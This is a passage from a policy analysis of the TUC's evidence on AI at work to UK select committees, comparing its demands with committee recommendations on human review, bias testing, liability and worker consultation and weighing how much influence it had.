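By contrast, Swedish trade unionists had told him that they feared old technology rather than new, because old technology makes them less productive. He put this down to their stake in the economy, and compared Sweden's 88 per cent bargaining coverage with 13 per cent in the UK private sector. The comparison leaves out Britain's public sector, where unions are stronger, so it exaggerates the gap. As he acknowledged, Sweden also has different tax, training and social security systems. Any of these might make workers less afraid of losing a job.

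For the economy as a whole, the TUC cited a March 2026 study from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, which found that labour's share of income had fallen in European regions with more AI patents, particularly industrial ones. This evidence is indirect, because patents show where people invent AI rather than where employers use it.

### The five-part strategy

The TUC's recommendations to the committee summarised the strategy it had published in August 2025:

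| Part | Main demands |
|---|---|
| Innovation for good work | A role for workers in governing public research bodies, and public investment in companies that create good jobs |
| Public services | In-house AI where possible, and union access and recognition in public contracts |
| Sharing the gains | Wider collective bargaining, workers on company boards and higher taxes on wealth |
| Regulation and rights | The TUC draft bill, protection for creative workers' copyright and better-funded enforcement |
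| Support during change | More training paid for by employers, an AI workforce plan for each industrial strategy sector and better social security |

A union can use a legal procedure to make an employer recognise it, and the TUC wants bargaining under that procedure to cover training, the organisation of work and new technology, including AI. It also wants sector-wide agreements beyond the one planned for social care. It proposes that workers elect a third of the board at companies with more than 250 staff, and that directors have to put long-term success first.

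The TUC asked for wealth taxes, the same tax rates on capital gains as on income, and a higher surcharge on bank profits. It also suggested tax incentives for technology that helps workers rather than replacing them. It wanted the government to make employers spend more on training, and to revive a fund for union learning representatives, who help colleagues find courses.

Some of these proposals pass the no-regrets test more easily than others. Better training would probably be useful even if AI changed little. Wealth taxes and worker directors might also be good policy, but people who oppose them for reasons unrelated to AI would regret them whatever effect AI has.

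### Involvement without a statute

The witnesses largely agreed that involving workers helps. Frey said that during the computer revolution the most productive firms tended to be those that let junior staff make decisions, because the people using a new technology are best placed to find out what it is good for (Q161). He said decentralised firms are adopting AI faster today. Wilson told the Business and Trade Committee that small firms that engaged their staff were much more likely to see a significant rise in revenue.

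The TUC's strategy gives the example of the Legal Aid Agency, which did not consult its case workers before introducing a system in 2016 to assess barristers' claims. The system got 19 per cent of claims wrong, compared with 3 per cent for the case workers, and a union representative was central to identifying the problem.

These examples do not prove that consultation caused the success, because well-run firms may both consult their staff and choose better software. They are even weaker evidence for statutory bargaining, because a manager can give staff a say without a union or a new law. Baroness Lane-Fox told the Business and Trade Committee about a new chief executive at Capita, the outsourcing company, who invited anyone in the business to redesign any part of it with AI. She wanted the government to focus on wide access, training and reskilling, and said that the latest employment law,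 which the TUC wants to extend, "was not designed for an AI-first world" (Q170).

The small-business witnesses also asked for practical help. Wilson and Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition suggested tax relief for adopting AI, and Wilson wanted a programme to help firms use it responsibly. Sellick wanted small firms' accounts moved online first so that AI could read them.

Voluntary involvement has limits. Cantwell-Corn told MPs that 80 per cent of workers in a survey by the communications union CWU had never been told about AI in their workplaces (Q156). Thomas's institute had found only "pockets of good practice" in eight case studies. Cantwell-Corn also pointed out that a company replacing drivers with driverless cars does not need to listen to the drivers (Q159). The driverless-car example is a better argument for legislation than the evidence on productivity, because an employer that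 no longer needs its workers has no business reason to involve them.

But a duty to inform and consult workers might be enough to give them a say. Bargaining also gives them some power over how the gains are divided, but the TUC offers little evidence of this. Its strategy cites OECD analysis that employers provide more training in countries where bargaining is widespread. It also describes a 2024 agreement between European banking unions and employers that provides for human oversight of hiring and disciplinary decisions and for AI training during working hours. Neither shows that bargaining has won workers a larger share of the gains from AI.

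## What the committees' reports took up

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited the TUC once in its two reports on AI governance. It made several recommendations much like the TUC's proposals but credited none of them to the TUC. Recommendations are counted as similar here only if they propose the same remedy, because many of the submissions raised the same concerns that AI could be biased or hard to understand.

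### One footnote in the interim report

In paragraph 73 of its interim report of August 2023, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited the TUC's point that it is hard to say which company in a supply chain is responsible for discrimination. Alongside this it cited the Ada Lovelace Institute, which wanted obligations on developers, providers and end users, and the AI company DeepMind. DeepMind also wanted to spread responsibility along the supply chain, but according to where harm was likely and who could practically comply. DeepMind's approach might leave much of the liability with employers, because they can most easily check how a tool treats their own applicants.

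The committee used the TUC's description of the problem but did not adopt its remedy, which was to make everyone in the chain liable unless they had taken reasonable steps. It recommended only that the government address liability along with eleven other challenges (paragraph 88).

The sections on bias and privacy (paragraphs 45–53) do not cite the TUC. The committee illustrated bias in employment software with a tool that associates women's names with traditionally female roles, and credited the software company Sage for the example. The privacy section is mostly about police use of facial recognition.

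The employment section (paragraphs 75–77) is about automation. The committee defined the challenge as disruption to the jobs people do and the jobs available, which leaves out software that manages people who keep their jobs. Sir Patrick Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser, thought the effect on jobs could be as big as that of the industrial revolution. The only trade unionist in the section is Equity's Paul Fleming, who accepted that AI was displacing some jobs but also saw "a whole new frontier of income potential" for his members. Performers may be able to license their voices, an option with no obvious equivalent for warehouse workers.

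The committee came closer to the TUC on the need for legislation, calling for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next session of Parliament (paragraph 106). But the only provision it suggested was a duty on regulators to have due regard to the white paper's principles, which would have given workers no new rights.

### The final report

In the final report of May 2024, the TUC appears only in the list of written evidence. The committee had heard nine more witnesses by then, all of them regulators, officials or ministers apart from the Prime Minister's representative for the AI Safety Summit. Even so, its recommendations were closer to the TUC's than those in the interim report:

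| What the TUC wanted | What the committee recommended | Paragraph | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of high-risk decisions | Trained people should always review algorithmic decisions in areas such as recruitment, and those affected should be able to challenge them | 161 | Matched |
| Published equality audits | Independent testing before use, and regular publication of statistics on bias | 140–141 | Largely matched |
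| Regulators with enough resources | More money for regulators, perhaps from an industry levy | 57 | Matched |
| Liability along the supply chain | Guidance on existing liability, and new statute "where appropriate" | 189 | Partly matched |
| A register of high-risk systems at work | Transparency records for more public bodies | 77 | Partly matched, public sector only |
| A personalised explanation | Regulators should put testing outputs first and accept that full explanation is impossible | 170–171 | Not matched |
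| A statutory duty to consult unions | None | – | Not matched |

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's recommendation on human review is the clearest match with the TUC's evidence, although it appears in a section on access to data. The TUC wanted workers to have a right to a review. The committee went further in one respect, because it wanted a person to check every such decision, so the call centre applicant with a stammer would not have had to ask for a review. But it did not say whether the law should require this, or what she could do if the employer ignored it.

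The committee also doubted how much a reviewer could achieve, warning in its summary that a "human in the loop" may be no match for a complex model. This is a serious problem when the reviewer has only the model's output to go on, but less so in recruitment, because a recruiter who cannot tell why the software gave an applicant a score of 52 can still listen to the interview.

The committee and the TUC disagreed about explainability. The committee quoted the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's finding that large language models were so complex that meaningful transparency was difficult, and concluded that regulation should allow for "the impossibility of total explainability". That may be right for a chatbot, but much algorithmic management is far simpler. An employer can explain in a sentence a rule that gives the fastest couriers the best shifts. The committee's conclusion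 covers "many AI models" and does not address these simpler cases. The testing it preferred would still help the TUC with discrimination, because a test can show that software marks down people who stammer even if nobody knows why.

The committee wanted companies to disclose bias the way they already disclose pay gaps. Gender pay gap reporting applies to employers with at least 250 staff, so using the same threshold for bias disclosure would partly address the objection about the cost to small firms. It would also exempt many employers that buy hiring software.

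In its section on employment (paragraphs 190–194), the committee called education the main tool for policymakers. It wanted workers to be able to "ask the right questions of the technology", but did not propose requiring employers to answer them. It also asked for a review of AI's effects on skills and employment, modelled on the 2017 Taylor Review of working practices. The committee did not ask for this review to cover algorithmic management, though it could have done so.

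The committee had meanwhile become less keen on a statute. It now said the next government should "stand ready" to legislate if the existing approach failed (paragraph 33), and suggested that the trigger might include a model's performance or the computing power used to train it. Those measures identify the most advanced models but could miss software that ranks job applicants, which can do harm with very little computing power.

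### The government's replies

Rishi Sunak's government responded to the interim report on 16 November 2023. It declined to rush into legislation and, according to Bristows' *AI Governance Update*, pointed to digital skills and adult retraining. The following month the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told the committee that every government would have to legislate eventually, but that hers would not do so before the election.

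A Labour government responded to the final report on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after its publication. It agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). This was firmer than the committee's recommendation, which was only that the government stand ready to legislate. But rules for developers of the most powerful models would not cover a call centre that buys scoring software, and probably not the small company that sells it.

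### Reports from other committees

The Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee, a predecessor of the committee that heard the TUC in 2026, came closer to the TUC's position on consultation in its April 2023 report on the labour market after the pandemic. The Future of Work Hub's *Post pandemic economic growth UK labour markets* describes a problem the TUC would recognise, in which employers bring in technology without involving workers, who become anxious when surveillance software sets their targets and monitors their performance. The committee thought employers had to earn trust through transparency, adequate safeguards and "ideally" consultation, according to Lewis Silkin's *Post pandemic economic growth UK labour markets* (2023).

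The word "ideally" makes this weaker than the statutory duty the TUC wanted. The committee also welcomed the government's approach to regulating AI, which the TUC soon afterwards called inadequate. It is unclear whether the TUC gave evidence on AI to this inquiry, so this is at most a partial match.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights took the subject further in its inquiry into human rights at work, to which the TUC had submitted written evidence (HRW0055). The witnesses at a hearing on 5 July (*Human rights at work*, 2023) were Anna Thomas of the Institute for the Future of Work, the Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl and the employment barrister Sian McKinley. It is unclear whether the inquiry produced a report.

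In its February 2024 report on large language models, a House of Lords committee considered imminent and widespread unemployment implausible, but it expected some disruption and accepted that some people would lose out. The TUC did not take part in that inquiry. Donelan (2024) replied on 17 April and agreed that these models would change the world as much as the internet had.

The September 2026 report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights is closer to the TUC's position on legislation than either report on AI governance. It found the existing law "patchy and confused" and asked for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses. The harms the committee had heard about included software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The TUC's proposed right over inaccurate data would cover some of the same cases, such as that of the warehouse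 worker whom a scanner wrongly recorded as idle.

The committee objected that powerful developers can pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot the risks. It wanted responsibility to lie with whoever is best placed to prevent harm. The TUC also wanted developers to be held responsible, but through tribunal claims. An employer might avoid liability more easily under the committee's principle if it could argue that only the developer could have prevented the harm.

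A new regulator would go beyond the TUC's main proposals, which relied on tribunals and better-funded existing bodies. It would address the TUC's complaint that nobody is in charge of AI at work, though a regulator for the whole economy might have other priorities. The report's summary does not say whether the bans should cover tools that infer workers' emotions, one of the technologies the TUC described in HRW0055. The EU bans these tools in workplaces except for medical or safety reasons. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee noted this in 2024 but did not recommend that the UK do the same.

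The committee's report at least partly matches the TUC's evidence on an AI Bill and on developers' responsibility. It is unclear whether the committee cited the TUC.

The government had two months, until mid-November, to respond. On 30 November, Burnham wrote to the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of Commons select committees (*PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*, 2026). In December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* reported that the Prime Minister wanted international principles before a British AI bill. Any workers' rights that depended on such a bill would also have to wait.

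The Business and Trade Committee's workforce inquiry suited the TUC's evidence better than any of these, because its terms covered costs and opportunities for workers as well as businesses. Two of its 30 witnesses came from unions, compared with one of 33 in the AI governance inquiry. The committee had not published a report from the workforce inquiry by 6 November 2026.

### The monitoring consultation

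The government has gone further on workplace monitoring than on a general AI law. The consultation it opened on 8 July 2026 covers any digital tool that collects, tracks, analyses or makes decisions using data about workers, according to BDBF's *Government launches consultation on regulating workplace monitoring technologies*. It therefore covers much of algorithmic management, despite the consultation's title. Birketts' *New rules for workplace monitoring* lists productivity monitoring, biometric systems and automated decision-making among the consultation's subjects.

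The mildest options are guidance and a statutory code of practice. The strongest is a legal duty to consult workers before introducing certain technologies, backed by protective awards, which an employer must pay staff if it fails to consult them. Such a duty would match the TUC's central demand more closely than anything in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's reports. But the UK government says the proposals are "not government policy", and they would not apply in Northern Ireland, where employment law is devolved.

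The TUC welcomed the consultation in its response of 28 September and reminded ministers of a promise Labour had made before taking office. Labour's *Plan to Make Work Pay* said that proposals for surveillance technology would be subject to "consultation and negotiation, with a view to agreement" with unions or elected staff representatives. A duty to consult might fall short of this, because an employer could listen to objections to a new tracking system and install it anyway. A duty to negotiate would require the employer to at least try to reach agreement, although the promise does not clearly give unions a veto.

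The consultation opened on the day the TUC's witness appeared, so the TUC's oral evidence cannot have prompted it. It more likely came from Labour's promise than from any select committee's report. Several of the TUC's member unions are affiliated to the Labour Party and have a say in its policy, so the TUC's ideas may have reached ministers through the party. The test of citing, adopting and matching would not detect that influence.

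### Why a match does not prove influence

The recommendation on regulators' funding shows how hard it is to trace the TUC's influence. The TUC warned in 2023 that regulators lacked resources, and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee later called for more money, but the committee could have reached that conclusion without reading the TUC's submission. Its report cites Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, who said Ofcom would need new resources to do more on AI, and the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which reported similar concerns from other regulators. A Lords committee had also found that some regulators were short of money for their existing work. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee then calculated that the government's £10 million, shared equally among 14 regulators, would give each about 0.0085 per cent of Microsoft's annual UK turnover.

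The committee gave no source for its recommendation on human review, so the origin is harder to trace. The Institute for the Future of Work and two employment law academics, Philippa Collins and Joe Atkinson, had also sent evidence. The white paper's principles included contestability and redress, and data protection law already restricted some decisions made entirely by machine.

The TUC's evidence is easiest to trace on liability. In the final report, the committee introduced its recommendation on liability by referring back to paragraphs 72 to 74 of the interim report, which cite the TUC. The TUC's evidence was therefore part of the material behind the recommendation, along with evidence from Cambridge researchers, the Ada Lovelace Institute and DeepMind. It probably had some influence, but there is no way to tell how much.

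The committee's recommendations include none of the TUC proposals that few others would have thought to make, such as reversing the burden of proof in discrimination claims about AI or giving unions a right to represent workers in data protection matters. The proposals that the committee did match could equally have come from a consumer group or a privacy campaigner. This suggests that the TUC had little influence of its own on the final report, although a submission can also shape how members and clerks think about a subject without being cited.

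### Why the uptake was uneven

The TUC was unlucky with its timing. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee records that the deadline for written evidence to its AI governance inquiry was 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The TUC had probably finished its submission, which was about software that manages workers, just before MPs became preoccupied with generative AI. The committee's interim report begins with a paragraph that ChatGPT wrote. By 2024 the committee was giving whole chapters to the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, and to regulation abroad.

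Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because other organisations faced the same deadline. Creative Commons, a non-profit that promotes open licensing, never appeared as a witness, but the committee cited its written evidence at least four times in the interim report. That evidence fitted several of the committee's twelve challenges, including bias, access to data and open-source software. The TUC's main subject was spread across the challenges on bias, privacy, explanation and liability, while the employment challenge covered a different subject.

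The committees' recommendations seem to reflect their remits. The most explicit support for consulting workers came from a committee studying the labour market, and the strongest call for legislation came from one studying rights. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee treated AI first as a technology, so its proposals were mostly about testing models and funding regulators. There are too few reports to be sure that remits explain these differences.

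Members' links with the TUC may have helped it get a hearing, but they explain less than they might appear to. Antonia Bance, a Labour MP who has sat on the business committee, used to work for the TUC. Justin Madders helped with the TUC's draft bill, although TUC records show that the advisory committee met only three times. Madders asked the TUC's witness about algorithmic management. He also told the hearing (Q153) that the Institute for the Future of Work, whose director was on the same panel, runs the secretariat of the all-party group on the future of work.

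But Madders had been the minister for employment rights from July 2024 to September 2025, and the government did not enact the bill in that time. The TUC's proposals could also get into a report without the help of sympathetic Labour MPs. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's final report recommended that people should always review algorithmic decisions in recruitment, and the five members who met to agree the report were all Conservatives.
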